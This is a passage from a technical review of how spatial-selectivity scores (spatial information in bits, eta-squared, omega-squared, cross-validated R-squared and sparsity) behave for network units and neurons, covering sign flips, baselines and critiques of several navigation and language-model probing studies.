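A tanh unit with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and input $x$ outputs $\tanh(w \cdot x + b)$. The hyperbolic tangent is an odd function, which means that $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. Reversing the signs of $w$ and $b$ therefore reverses the output and does nothing else. If we also reverse the unit's outgoing weight $v$, the next unit receives

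$$(-v)\,\tanh(-w \cdot x - b) = v\,\tanh(w \cdot x + b),$$

exactly as before. In a recurrent network, the weight from a unit to itself counts as both incoming and outgoing, so it flips twice and stays the same. The unit's starting value has to flip as well.

LSTM units can be flipped in the same way. An LSTM unit adds tanh-shaped updates to a running memory and outputs the tanh of that memory, multiplied by a gate. To flip the unit, we reverse the signs of the weights and bias that produce the updates, and of every weight applied to the unit's memory or output. The gates then receive the same inputs as before. Each of the 256 LSTM units in the network that Kanitscheider and Fiete trained can be flipped independently, so there are $2^{256}$ versions of that network with identical behaviour. If the initial weights are as likely to be positive as negative, nothing in training favours one version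 over another.

ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and GELU are not odd functions, so their units have a fixed orientation. Whether a residual-stream coordinate can be flipped exactly depends on the normalisation that many transformers apply before each layer. The flip is exact if the normalisation only divides by the overall magnitude. If it first subtracts the average over all coordinates, flipping one coordinate changes that average and so affects the others.

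Unit 5's values are too large for a tanh unit, but dividing them by 4 brings them into range without changing bits per activation. Two researchers could then train networks that behave identically but give this unit opposite signs, subtract the minimum in both, and report scores that differ by a factor of almost five. Rectifying has the same problem. Taking absolute values avoids it, and if the positive and negative parts are scored separately, flipping the sign only swaps the two scores. Researchers could also subtract the minimum from both the original map and its negated copy and keep the higher score, although nearly flat maps would still be a problem. Eta-squared avoids the issue because neither flipping the sign nor adding a constant changes it.

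### What studies of signed units report

Lin and colleagues compared their maze agent with one built around an LSTM. The spatial information formula is safe for their own agent, whose units cannot go negative because the input features and the decoder both use ReLU and the chains in between only pass the features along. The LSTM agent could easily produce bins with negative activity, but their definition of the score has no rule for these, only one for bins with zero activity. In the text, they describe the LSTM units' maps as non-localised without citing a score.

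The colour scale of each map in that comparison runs from the map's own minimum to its own maximum. This has the same visual effect as rescaling each map to 0–1. It hides the baseline, so units 1 and 2 would look identical.

Kanitscheider and Fiete plotted the "spatial selectivity" of their LSTM units and found a long-tailed distribution, with a few highly selective units and many weakly selective ones. They note that spatial information in the hippocampus is also concentrated in a small set of neurons. The main text gives neither a formula for selectivity nor a method for handling negative activations, and it lists nonnegative activations among the biological constraints to try in future. The missing formula matters for the comparison because a score that divides by the mean can produce a long tail by itself when some units' means are near zero. There is no sign that this happened here,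 but a reader can't rule it out.

Other studies don't measure selectivity in bits. *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks* (Jude and Hennig, 2020) describes a 380-unit LSTM network trained first to predict the wall colours an agent would see next in a T-shaped maze, and then to find rewards there. Jude and Hennig defined a place field as a connected area where a unit's average activity exceeds 30% of its peak, a threshold they took from experiments on rats. They report well-isolated fields, but also consistent activity outside the fields at the cue points in 56% of units.

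Defining a field by a percentage of the peak assumes that the lowest possible output is zero, and the description of the fields has no rule for negative outputs. By this definition, unit 5 has a field covering bins 2, 3 and 4. If its sign is flipped, the field is bin 1 alone. A unit that was negative everywhere, with a peak of −0.2, would have a threshold of −0.06, which is above the peak, so it would have no field.

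In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) studied agents that learned to use a shortcut in a simulated maze. They mapped the activity of 64 gated recurrent units, which are simpler relatives of LSTM units and also output values between −1 and 1. They standardised each map to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then coloured it red where the unit was above its average and blue where it was below. No value in such a map represents silence, and flipping a unit's sign only swaps the colours. The Skaggs formula wouldn't work on these maps because every unit has a mean of zero. They instead measured how consistently each unit activated within a region, which seems a sensible choice for signed units. Their finding that spatial representations form early in training and settle before the agents have mastered navigation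 therefore doesn't depend on any of the repairs above.

### Nonnegative units with a high baseline

The choice of silent level also matters for units that never go negative. Adding a constant to every bin doesn't change the differences between bins, but it raises the mean that the formula divides by. Unit 1, with means of 8, 0, 0 and 0, scores 2 bits per activation. Adding 1 to all of its activations lowers the score to 0.79, adding 10 lowers it to 0.055, and adding 100 lowers it to 0.0008. Position is exactly as easy to read out in each case, because the constant shifts every activation by the same amount.

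Unit 2 already has such a baseline, which is why its score is low. An observer who has to decide at each step whether the agent is in bin 1 can use unit 2 by saying yes whenever its activation is above 11. That threshold is about 3.5 standard deviations from the means on either side, so if the noise is roughly bell-shaped, the observer is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With unit 1, the best rule is to say yes whenever the unit is active. This misses three quarters of the visits to bin 1, so the observer is wrong on 19% of all steps.

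The actual mutual information between position and a single activation is also higher for unit 2 than for unit 1. It is about 0.81 bits for unit 2, which is nearly all the information there is about whether the agent is in bin 1, and 0.13 bits for unit 1. The Skaggs formula ranks them in the opposite order.

Researchers who image calcium in neurons have to set a baseline before computing spatial information, because a cell's resting brightness carries no information about position. Climer and Dombeck normalised each brightness trace around the 8th percentile of a sliding three-second window, then kept only the upward deflections that were too large and long to be noise, which they identified by comparing upward with downward deflections. This works because spikes only make the indicator brighter, so a downward deflection must come from something else. The comparison doesn't help with a tanh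 unit, because its downward deflections may carry just as much information about position as its upward ones.

Baselines probably explain part of the contrast that Amil and colleagues found between dense and sparse networks, which differed in spatial information even though a linear decoder recovered position equally well from both. All of the scored units use ReLU, and many units in the dense networks were active almost everywhere. The sparse networks were trained with an extra penalty on units that are active together. Because ReLU units cannot go negative, two of them avoid the penalty entirely only if they are never active at the same time, so the penalty pushes baselines towards zero. Baselines also affect the count of place fields. Amil and colleagues marked the bins where a unit exceeded 20% of its maximum and discarded connected areas that covered more than half of the space. Unit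 2 exceeds 20% of its maximum everywhere, so by this rule it has no field.

### When the penalty on baselines is justified

A good argument for penalising a baseline is that, after a ReLU, an activation of zero contributes nothing to any later unit, whatever the outgoing weights are. Unit 1 therefore affects the rest of the network only in bin 1, while unit 2 affects it everywhere. If the question is where in the room a unit has any influence, unit 2 is unselective and its low score is correct. The network fixes the silent level, so the researcher doesn't have to pick one. In Lin and colleagues' agent, for example, each input feature is standardised and passes on a signal only when it exceeds a threshold of 2.43, so it is silent about 97.5% of the time.

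The argument is even stronger for neurons, because a spike is the same event whether it comes from the baseline or a place field. If most of a neuron's spikes occur outside the field, each spike carries little information about where the animal is.

But the argument is weaker for a ReLU unit that never reaches zero. Such a unit always operates on the straight part of the function, where changing its bias just shifts its output. We could lower unit 2's bias by 8, which would turn its means into 4, 2, 2 and 2. If we then raised the bias of each later unit by 8 times its weight from unit 2, those units would receive the same input as before and the network would behave identically. Yet unit 2's score would rise from 0.005 to 0.078 bits, about sixteenfold. Its baseline is therefore as much a convention as the sign of a tanh unit. We couldn't shift unit 1 this way, because it is at zero most of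 the time and the ReLU would cut off anything lower.

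## Eta-squared and other variance-explained scores

Eta-squared is the share of the variance in a unit's activation that comes from differences between position bins. A constant baseline adds no variance, so it doesn't affect eta-squared. This avoids a weakness of the score in bits, which changes when unit 2's bias is lowered even though the network behaves the same.

### Splitting the variance

Over a recording of $N$ steps, the total variance of a unit's activation is

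$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t (a_t - \bar m)^2.$$

For a step in bin $i$, the deviation from the overall mean has two parts:

$$a_t - \bar m = (a_t - m_i) + (m_i - \bar m).$$

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term, $2(a_t - m_i)(m_i - \bar m)$. Within a bin, $m_i - \bar m$ is the same at every step, and the deviations $a_t - m_i$ add up to zero because $m_i$ is their mean. The cross terms therefore cancel, which leaves

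$$T = \sum_i p_i\,(m_i - \bar m)^2 + \sum_i p_i\, v_i = B + W.$$

$B$ is the between-bin variance and $W$ is the average within-bin variance. Eta-squared is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{B}{T} = \frac{B}{B + W}.$$

Eta-squared is 0 if every bin has the same mean activation and 1 if the bin means differ but activation never varies within a bin. It is undefined for a unit whose activation never changes, because the total variance is 0.

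| Unit | Between-bin variance | Within-bin variance | Eta-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 48 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1/12 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.3125 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

Unit 2 ranks first because its small bump is steady, and unit 1 ranks last because its activity in bin 1 is erratic.

The occupancies $p_i$ appear in both sums, so the score also depends on how much time the agent spends in each bin. Suppose the agent spent 5% of its time in bin 1 instead of 25%, and unit 2's spread is the same in every bin. Unit 2's between-bin variance would fall from 0.75 to 0.19 and its eta-squared from 0.9 to 0.70, even though the unit had not changed.

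### The same number from a regression

Eta-squared is older than the study of place cells. According to *Demystifying Omega Squared* (Kroes and Finley, 2023), Karl Pearson defined eta in 1905 as the "correlation ratio". Ronald Fisher later brought its square into the analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the means of several groups by splitting the variance as above. In regression, the same quantity is called R-squared.

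The regression in question has one indicator per bin, a variable $d_{ti}$ that is 1 when the agent is in bin $i$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise:

$$a_t = \sum_i \beta_i\, d_{ti} + e_t.$$

Exactly one indicator is 1 at each step, so $\beta_i$ is simply the prediction for every step in bin $i$. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean, so $\beta_i = m_i$. The errors that remain are the deviations from the bin means, and their variance is $W$. R-squared is therefore

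$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{W}{T} = \frac{B}{T} = \eta^2.$$

This regression can fit a map of any shape, and no prediction that uses only the current bin can fit the recording better.

A regression on the raw coordinates is much more restrictive. With a single coordinate $x$, it predicts $a_t = \alpha + \beta x_t$, which allows only a steady rise or fall across the space. For a noiseless unit with means of 0, 4, 4 and 0, the rise on one side cancels the equal fall on the other, so the best slope and R-squared are both zero, even though eta-squared is 1.

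If we use the bin number as the coordinate for the five units, unit 3 still scores 0.8 because its means lie on a straight line. Unit 2 drops to 0.54, unit 5 to 0.45, unit 1 to 0.12 and unit 4 to 0.1. Unit 3, the ramp, now ranks first, and units 1 and 4 swap places at the bottom. Two papers that both report "variance explained by position" may therefore be reporting quite different quantities.

### Shifts, scale and sign

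Suppose we multiply all of a unit's activations by a constant $c$ and add a constant $d$. Every bin mean becomes $c\,m_i + d$, and the overall mean becomes $c\,\bar m + d$. The $d$ cancels from all the deviations, and the $c$ multiplies each of them, so

$$\frac{c^2 B}{c^2 B + c^2 W} = \frac{B}{B + W}.$$

The score is the same for any nonzero $c$. Setting $c = -1$ flips the sign, so unit 5 scores 0.75 in either orientation, and there is no need to decide which of its activation levels counts as silence. Unit 2 scores 0.9 whether its baseline is 10 or 2. All $2^{256}$ sign-flipped versions of the network that Kanitscheider and Fiete trained would give the same list of scores. Rectification can change the score, so it still matters whether the values were logged before or after the activation function.

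Eta-squared does not measure how much a unit's activation varies overall. A unit whose activation differs by only a billionth from bin to bin still scores 1 if its activation is always the same within each bin. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022) reports a similar case. It ranks a network's hidden units by how much they help to predict a given quantity, and the top unit for the agent's position relative to its starting point looked constant throughout an episode. The unit's variance over all the validation episodes was $4.9 \times 10^{-9}$, so its activation typically differed from its mean by about 0.00007.

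The paper suggests that the unit's changes may be real but too small to see beside those of other units, or that the unit may carry the information only in combination with others. The paper did not rank units by eta-squared, but doing so could pick out such a unit just as easily. Reporting the total variance next to the score would expose these cases. A tiny variance doesn't prove that a unit is irrelevant, though, because large outgoing weights can make up for it.

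### F, omega-squared and epsilon-squared

ANOVA software usually reports the F ratio. With $K$ bins, it is

$$F = \frac{N B/(K-1)}{N W/(N-K)} = \frac{\eta^2}{1-\eta^2}\cdot\frac{N-K}{K-1}.$$

If position has no effect and the steps are independent, the numerator and denominator of F both estimate the noise variance, so F is close to 1.

Eta-squared itself is biased upwards. Even when position has no effect, the bin means from a finite recording differ a little by chance, and eta-squared counts those differences as explained variance. Two corrected versions subtract the amount expected from chance. Truman Kelley proposed epsilon-squared in 1935 and William Hays omega-squared in 1963. With $s^2 = N W/(N-K)$ for the noise variance estimated from the recording, they are

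$$\varepsilon^2 = \frac{N B - (K-1)\,s^2}{N T}, \qquad \omega^2 = \frac{N B - (K-1)\,s^2}{N T + s^2}.$$

Epsilon-squared equals the adjusted R-squared of regression. Omega-squared also enlarges the denominator slightly. Both fall below zero when F is below 1.

For the five units, suppose the recording has 304 steps, or 76 per bin.

| Unit | Eta-squared | F | Epsilon-squared | Omega-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
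| 1 | 0.2 | 25 | 0.192 | 0.191 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 900 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 400 | 0.798 | 0.797 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.495 | 0.494 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 300 | 0.748 | 0.747 |

The corrections are small here, but they grow as the recording gets shorter. If the same means and variances came from only 16 steps, unit 1 would have an F of 1 and an omega-squared of 0, and unit 2 would have an omega-squared of 0.87.

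The order of the units is the same in every column, which is no accident. F increases with eta-squared when $N$ and $K$ are fixed. The other two scores can be written as

$$\varepsilon^2 = 1 - (1-\eta^2)\,\frac{N-1}{N-K}, \qquad \omega^2 = \frac{(K-1)(F-1)}{(K-1)(F-1) + N},$$

and both increase with eta-squared as well. Researchers normally log all units of a network over the same steps and sort them into the same bins, so these corrections can change the values but never the ranking.

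Ranking units by epsilon-squared instead of eta-squared can change their order when their recordings differ in length. Suppose one unit has an eta-squared of 0.40 from 100 steps and another has 0.30 from 1,000 steps, both over 25 bins. Their epsilon-squared values are 0.21 and 0.28, so the second unit now ranks higher.

F is especially hard to compare across recordings because it grows with the number of observations. This matters for research on human place cells, where F is the usual score. *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans* (Zhang, Donoghue and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 studies of single human neurons, 8 of which use ANOVA, the earliest by Ekstrom and colleagues in 2003. Only one of the 22 rodent studies it lists uses ANOVA.

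Zhang and colleagues reanalysed recordings from four rats running along a track and from 19 epilepsy patients who were carried along a virtual track. They computed each neuron's firing rate in each position bin on every run, then tested whether the mean rates differed between bins. The F statistic reached about 400 in the rats but only 3.12 in the patients. They set the significance threshold by shifting the spikes in time relative to the positions, which gave about 2.0 for the rats and 1.6 for the patients.

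Those two similar boundaries correspond to very different shares of variance. A human session had 64 runs over 40 bins, which makes 2,560 firing rates if every run covers every bin. An F of 1.6 then corresponds to an eta-squared of about 0.024, and the highest human F, 3.12, to only about 0.046. A rat session with the minimum of 15 runs over 20 bins has 300 firing rates, so an F of 2.0 gives an eta-squared of about 0.12. Reporting eta-squared or omega-squared would have shown these differences directly.

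Neuroscientists use omega-squared, though often for variables other than place. *Static and dynamic coding in distinct cell types during associative learning* uses it as the percentage of explained variance for neurons in the prefrontal cortex. The paper's printed formula omits the division by $N-K$ in the noise variance. The analysis code presumably includes it, but the printed formula would give unit 3 a score of 0.17 instead of 0.80.

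*Enhanced neural plasticity in monkey TE compared to TEO during learning* uses omega-squared to measure how strongly neurons in the visual cortex depend on the category of an image. The paper calls this estimator unbiased, while Kroes and Finley more cautiously call it much less biased than eta-squared.

### Where the variance within bins comes from

A network with frozen weights often has no noise, because the same inputs in the same order produce the same activations. Unless the researchers add randomness, as *REMI* does by masking inputs, all of the within-bin variance comes from differences between visits to the same bin. In a brain recording, by contrast, it is natural to think of within-bin variance as mostly noise.

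The agent's position inside a bin can contribute to within-bin variance. Unit 3's mean activation rises by 1 from each bin to the next. If its activation also rises steadily within each bin, and the agent spends equal time in all parts of a bin, this rise alone produces a variance of 1/12, about a quarter of the unit's within-bin variance. Smaller bins would turn part of that 1/12 into between-bin variance.

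Memory can also make a unit's activation vary within a position bin. Jude and Hennig ran their agent up the stem of a T-shaped maze, played it a cue tone halfway, and then kept it still at the choice point while the network repeatedly received the same observation. Any change in a unit's activation during this wait comes from the network's memory, because neither the position nor the input changes. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) describes a predictive model of movement through a branching maze, in which some units responded to whole subtrees and others to specific paths. The paper notes that tuning in the model's recurrent state can reflect the route so far. A unit that is active at a junction on only one route will vary within the junction's bin, however reliable it is.

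Heading and view can do the same if a unit responds to a place only when the agent faces a certain way.

Suppose a unit outputs 8 when the agent is in bin 1 facing east and 0 otherwise, and the agent faces east and west equally often in every bin. The bin means are 4, 0, 0 and 0. The between-bin variance is 3 and the average within-bin variance is 4, so eta-squared is 0.43. Position and heading together fully determine this unit's output, yet it scores lower than unit 4, which has two noisy fields.

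A two-factor ANOVA on position and heading accounts for the rest of the variance. Of the total of 7, position explains 3, heading explains 1, and the interaction, which depends on the combination of the two, explains the other 3. None of the variance is noise. Position's share, 0.43, therefore correctly measures how well position alone predicts the activation, but it is too low as a measure of the unit's reliability.

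Some software instead reports partial eta-squared, which leaves the other factors out of the denominator. For this unit, the partial score for position is $3/(3+0) = 1$. The partial score for heading is also 1, although heading explains only a seventh of the variance. In a noiseless network, any factor that has an effect gets a partial score of 1 once the analysis includes everything else that influences the unit, so the score is then useless for ranking units.

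Averaging the activations over headings first has a similar effect. It leaves one value per bin (4, 0, 0 and 0) and no variance within bins, so eta-squared rises to 1. Averaging over repeated visits also inflates the score. If unit 1's activations on different visits are independent, averaging 20 visits to each bin reduces its within-bin variance from 48 to 2.4 and raises its eta-squared from 0.2 to 0.83. Zhang and colleagues also found that smoothing the firing-rate maps raised F. A reported value is hard to interpret without knowing whether each observation was a single time step, a whole run or an average of many runs.

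Eta-squared can also miss a dependence on position completely, because it measures only differences between bin means. For example, a tanh-like unit might output 1 when the agent is in bin 1 facing east, −1 when it is there facing west, and 0 everywhere else. Any nonzero output then means the agent is in bin 1. But if the two headings are equally common in bin 1, the mean output is zero in every bin, so eta-squared is zero.

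### High scores without a compact field

Unit 3 scores 0.8 without having a field, because the increase in its mean from one bin to the next is large compared with the spread inside a bin. Shuffling its four means among the bins, along with their spreads, wouldn't change the score, because the formula doesn't use the layout of the bins. In a room with 100 bins, a noiseless unit with a different random mean in each bin would score 1.

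A compact field is even a disadvantage when the height of the field and the noise stay the same. If a unit is higher by $h$ inside its field than outside, and the agent spends a share $f$ of its time in the field, the between-bin variance is

$$B = h^2 f\,(1-f).$$

This is largest at $f = 1/2$, when the agent spends half its time in the field. With a height of 4 and a within-bin variance of 1, a field that covers one of 25 equally visited bins scores 0.38, while one that covers half the space scores 0.8.

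Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect in simulated neurons with bell-shaped fields on a track of 50 bins. F was highest when the field's standard deviation was about 6 to 8 bins and fell for narrower and wider fields. If we ignore the ends of the track, the between-bin variance of a bell-shaped field on a track of length $L$ peaks at a standard deviation of $L/(4\sqrt{\pi})$. For $L = 50$ this is about 7 bins, which agrees well with the simulations.

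Their result for baselines is more puzzling, because F dropped and then roughly levelled off as they raised the baseline, although adding a constant cannot change F by itself. Perhaps the simulation set negative firing rates to zero. That would remove some of the noise at low baselines, with less effect as the baseline rises.

A unit can score 1 without responding to position. The corridor unit from the first section responds only to heading, but it also scores 1 because the agent always faced the same way within each half of the corridor.

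### Testing the map on new data

Eta-squared uses the same steps to compute the bin means and to judge how well they fit. Cross-validation separates these tasks. The researcher computes the bin means $\hat m_i$ from one part of the recording (the training set) and uses them to predict the activations in another part (the test set). The score is

$$R^2_{\text{cv}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{t\,\text{in test}} (a_t - \hat m_{i(t)})^2}{\sum_{t\,\text{in test}} (a_t - \bar a_{\text{test}})^2},$$

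where $i(t)$ is the agent's bin at step $t$ and $\bar a_{\text{test}}$ is the mean activation in the test set. It is negative if the map predicts worse than that mean does. With $n$ independent training visits to each bin, the expected squared error is about $1 + 1/n$ times the noise variance, because the estimated means are themselves slightly off. A unit that ignores position therefore scores slightly below zero on average.

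*The cerebellum promotes sequential foraging strategies* uses this approach for hippocampal neurons. It divides the recording into ten parts and predicts a neuron's firing in each part from the place field estimated on the others. *Spatial modulation of visual responses arises in cortex with active navigation*, a study of mice in a virtual corridor, keeps only neurons whose position profile explains more than 5% of the variance. It then computes separate profiles from odd and even trials and finds each neuron's preferred position from the odd ones. This is a sensible precaution because every noisy profile has a peak, which should reappear in the even trials only if the preference is real.

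Consecutive steps in a network's recording are often nearly identical, with the agent in almost the same spot and memory state. If one step is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the test data are hardly independent of the training data. Holding out whole trajectories avoids this.

The split also determines which kinds of instability lower a unit's score. Suppose a noiseless unit outputs 8 in bin 1 and 0 elsewhere during the first half of a recording, then switches to bin 2 for the second half. Its eta-squared over the whole recording is 0.33. Random splits would give nearly the same value, because the training and test sets would each include data from both halves. If we train on the first half and test on the second, the map predicts activity in bin 1 when the unit is active only in bin 2, and the score is −1.67. If the weights are frozen, a unit is unlikely to switch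 like this unless the agent's memory or behaviour changes, which a researcher would probably want to know about.

If units are stable and share the same splits, ranking them by cross-validated score should give nearly the same order as ranking them by eta-squared. A unit that ranks much lower by the cross-validated score is worth checking.

### Language-model units in a grid world

Network studies seem to use eta-squared over position bins only rarely. *From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) uses a close relative in its search for position-selective units in a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. The model steered an agent towards a goal on a 5 by 5 grid by answering "up", "down", "left" or "right". Before each move, it received a text description of the grid in one of six formats, such as coordinates, a symbol drawing or prose. All six formats contained the same information.

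Martorell ran 50 trials per format with 3 to 10 moves each, which gives 150 to 500 data points. For each unit and cell, he fitted a linear regression that used the unit's activation at the start of the model's answer to predict whether the agent was in that cell.

This regression runs in the opposite direction from the one behind eta-squared, but with a single predictor, R-squared is the squared correlation, which is the same in both directions. The score therefore equals eta-squared computed with two bins, the chosen cell and everything else. Units 1, 2 and 5 would keep their scores for bin 1, because their other three bins all have the same mean. Unit 4 would fall from 0.5 to 0.17 whichever bin we choose, and unit 3 would reach at most 0.48. The test therefore favours units that distinguish one cell from the rest. A unit like unit 5, whose activation dips in its cell, would also pass a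 standard test of the slope.

With 32 layers of 4,096 units and 25 cells, there were about 3.3 million tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 160,000 would be significant by chance alone. Martorell used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$. A unit needs an R-squared of roughly 0.06 to pass with 500 data points, and roughly 0.2 with 150. The number of significant units therefore depends partly on the amount of data. The test also treats the moves within a trial as independent, although the agent usually moves to a neighbouring cell and the prompt includes the earlier moves.

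In any single format, hundreds to thousands of units per layer passed for some cell. But similar positions produce similar prompts, so a unit may be responding to a piece of text, much as a unit in a maze may respond to a view. Martorell therefore looked for units that passed for the same cell in all six formats, and found none. He then tested other spatial features and found 448 units that correlated with the agent's $x$ coordinate in every format, 258 that correlated with its $y$ coordinate, and 373 that distinguished border cells from the rest. Each count was higher than the one he got after shuffling the units within each layer.

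Martorell takes the lack of single-cell units as a sign that the model doesn't represent position the way place cells do. That may be right, but the tests made units that track a coordinate easier to detect than units that prefer a single cell. The agent is in any one cell on only a small share of moves, while every move contributes to a correlation with $x$. The single-cell tests also had a threshold 25 times stricter, and a unit had to pass six times. A unit with a moderate preference for one cell could easily have failed in at least one format.

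Martorell also trained regressions that used a whole layer at once to predict the positions of the agent and the goal. All 192 models had an R-squared of 1.0 on their training data, as expected, because a regression with 4,096 predictors can fit any few hundred data points perfectly. Models trained on shuffled targets had strongly negative R-squared values on held-out data. The real models did better than the shuffled ones in every layer when tested on the format they had learned from, so the layers contain information about the grid.

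Finally, he silenced the units that correlated with the agent's position in all six formats. The model then reached the goal in 62% of 50 trials, compared with 59% of 100 trials when intact. These results give no evidence that the model relied on these units to navigate, although a drop of around ten percentage points could have gone undetected with so few trials.

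## Sparsity and coherence

Sparsity, like the Skaggs formula, uses only the occupancies and the activation map:

$$\alpha = \frac{\bar m^2}{\sum_i p_i\, m_i^2} = \frac{\bar m^2}{\bar m^2 + B}.$$

The numerator is the squared mean of the map. The denominator is its mean square, which equals the squared mean plus the between-bin variance $B$. A flat map has no between-bin variance, so its sparsity is 1, the highest possible value. A low value means that the activity is concentrated in few positions, so a unit with very sparse activity confusingly has a low sparsity.

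The score is easiest to interpret for a unit that is silent in some bins and has the same mean activation $h$ in all the others. If the agent spends a share $f$ of its time in the active bins, the squared mean is $f^2h^2$ and the mean square is $fh^2$, so the sparsity is $f$. Unit 1 is active in one of four equally visited bins and scores 0.25, and unit 4 is active in two and scores 0.5. Units 2 and 3 are active in every bin and score 0.993 and 0.833.

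### From stored memories to place fields

The ratio comes from the theory of memory. In *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, Treves and Rolls (1991) studied how many patterns of activity a network can store when it must restore each complete pattern from part of it. They found that the sparsity $\alpha$ of the patterns matters most. For sparse patterns, the number that the network can retrieve per connection is proportional to $1/(\alpha \ln(1/\alpha))$, so lowering the sparsity from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the capacity about fivefold.

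If every cell is either silent or firing at one fixed rate, the sparsity $\alpha$ is the fraction of cells that are active in a pattern. Real firing rates are graded, so a ratio of averages is more useful than a count. In one of Treves and Rolls's examples, the active cells' rates follow an exponential distribution, with many low rates and a few high ones, and the fraction of active cells is $2\alpha$. Sparsity cannot exceed the active fraction, and it is lower when the active cells fire at different rates.

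Treves and Rolls averaged over the cells in a pattern. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, applied the same ratio to one cell at a time, averaging over 68 images shown to macaques. Replacing the images with position bins, weighted by occupancy, gives the score for place cells. Cubero, Marsili and Roudi (2019), in *Multiscale relevance and informative encoding in neuronal spike trains*, trace that use to a 1996 paper by Skaggs and others.

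Averaging over units and averaging over positions can give very different results for the same network. If every unit had unit 1's map, each would have a sparsity of 0.25 across positions, but all units would be active together in bin 1.

### Versions that run in opposite directions

Lifetime sparseness reverses the score and rescales it. With $K$ bins, it is

$$L = \frac{1 - \alpha}{1 - 1/K}.$$

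"Lifetime" means that the average is taken over the conditions one cell encounters, not over cells. If the bins are equally visited and no activation is negative, $\alpha$ is at least $1/K$, so $L$ ranges from 0 for a flat map to 1 for a map with a single active bin.

Other versions of the score are also called sparsity. Cubero and colleagues subtract the ratio from 1 without rescaling. *Spatial coding dysfunction and network instability in the aging medial entorhinal cortex* uses the reciprocal of the ratio, so a flat map scores 1 and more concentrated firing scores higher. The paper describes this score as a measure of how much of a virtual track a cell's firing covers, although a higher score means less coverage. *Firing patterns of ventral hippocampal neurons predict the exploration of anxiogenic locations* mentions "coverage" as another name for sparsity, and that name arguably suits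 the original ratio better.

| Unit | Sparsity, $\alpha$ | $1-\alpha$ | Lifetime sparseness | $1/\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 1.007 |
| 3 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.222 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 2 |

A reported sparsity of 0.75 could mean that a unit is active in three of four bins or in only one, depending on the version. All four columns contain the same information for a fixed number of bins, so the choice of version doesn't matter as long as the paper states its formula.

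### How sparsity limits the score in bits

Sparsity sets an upper limit on bits per activation. Bits per activation are the average of $\log_2(m_i/\bar m)$, weighted by the activation shares $q_i = p_i m_i/\bar m$. Because the logarithm curves downwards, an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality):

$$I_{\text{act}} = \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{m_i}{\bar m} \;\le\; \log_2 \sum_i q_i \frac{m_i}{\bar m} = \log_2 \frac{\sum_i p_i\, m_i^2}{\bar m^2} = \log_2 \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

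The two sides are equal only if $m_i/\bar m$ is the same in every bin with a nonzero share, meaning that in each bin the unit is either silent or at one fixed level. Units 1 and 4 meet this condition, and their scores of 2 bits and 1 bit equal $\log_2 4$ and $\log_2 2$. Unit 3 has 0.154 bits, against a limit of 0.263. For a nearly flat map, such as unit 2's, the score is about half the limit (0.0048 bits against 0.0098).

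Two maps with the same sparsity can still differ in bits. The maps 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3, 1, 1, 1, both used earlier as repairs of unit 5, have a sparsity of 0.75, but the first scores 0.415 bits per activation and the second 0.21. The first reaches the maximum for this sparsity because it is silent in one bin and equally active in the others, while the second is active in every bin.

### What sparsity assumes about sign and baseline

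In the sparsity formula, as in the Skaggs formula, an activation of zero means the unit is silent. Adding 1 to all of unit 1's activations raises its sparsity from 0.25 to 0.43, and adding 10 raises it to 0.92. Multiplying the activations by a nonzero constant, even a negative one, leaves sparsity unchanged because the squared constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

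Rolls and Tovee show how much the baseline can affect sparsity in real data. They recorded the responses of face-selective neurons to 23 faces and 45 other scenes. The average sparsity was 0.65 with the firing rates as recorded. It fell to 0.33 when they first subtracted each neuron's spontaneous rate (its rate before an image appeared) and set negative results to zero.

They put more weight on the first figure because, in models of memory networks, a cell passes its full firing rate to the next cell. They also warn that subtracting the spontaneous rate causes problems when a neuron fires below that rate for some images, and suggest subtracting the neuron's lowest rate instead. For a network unit, the drawback of subtracting the lowest bin mean, as described earlier, is that even a nearly flat map gets a silent bin.

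Problems caused by mixed signs are harder to notice with sparsity than with the Skaggs formula, which usually produces an error or an absurd number. Sparsity always gives a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a tanh unit outputs −0.5 everywhere in the left half of a room and 1 everywhere in the right half. Its squared mean is 0.0625 and its mean square is 0.625, so its sparsity is 0.1. That score suggests a field covering a tenth of the room, but the unit's output is never zero.

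Unit 5 has a mean of zero, so its sparsity is 0. This shows that its map has negative entries, because a nonnegative map over four equally visited bins can't score below 0.25. But a map with negative entries can also score above 0.25, so a score above that minimum isn't necessarily sound.

### Lifetime sparseness in an early navigation network

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, scored a network's units by lifetime sparseness. They trained its 100 recurrent units to track a simulated animal's location from its speed and heading. Some units developed several fields in a regular lattice, like the grid cells of the entorhinal cortex. Others responded along walls or in bands.

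Cueva and Wei compared how strongly each unit depended on position, heading and speed by giving it a score for each. The position score was lifetime sparseness, the heading score was the difference between the highest and lowest points of the unit's average response, and the speed score was the slope of a fitted line. Doubling a unit's activations would double its heading and speed scores but leave its position score unchanged, so the relation between the scores depends partly on the scale of each unit's activations.

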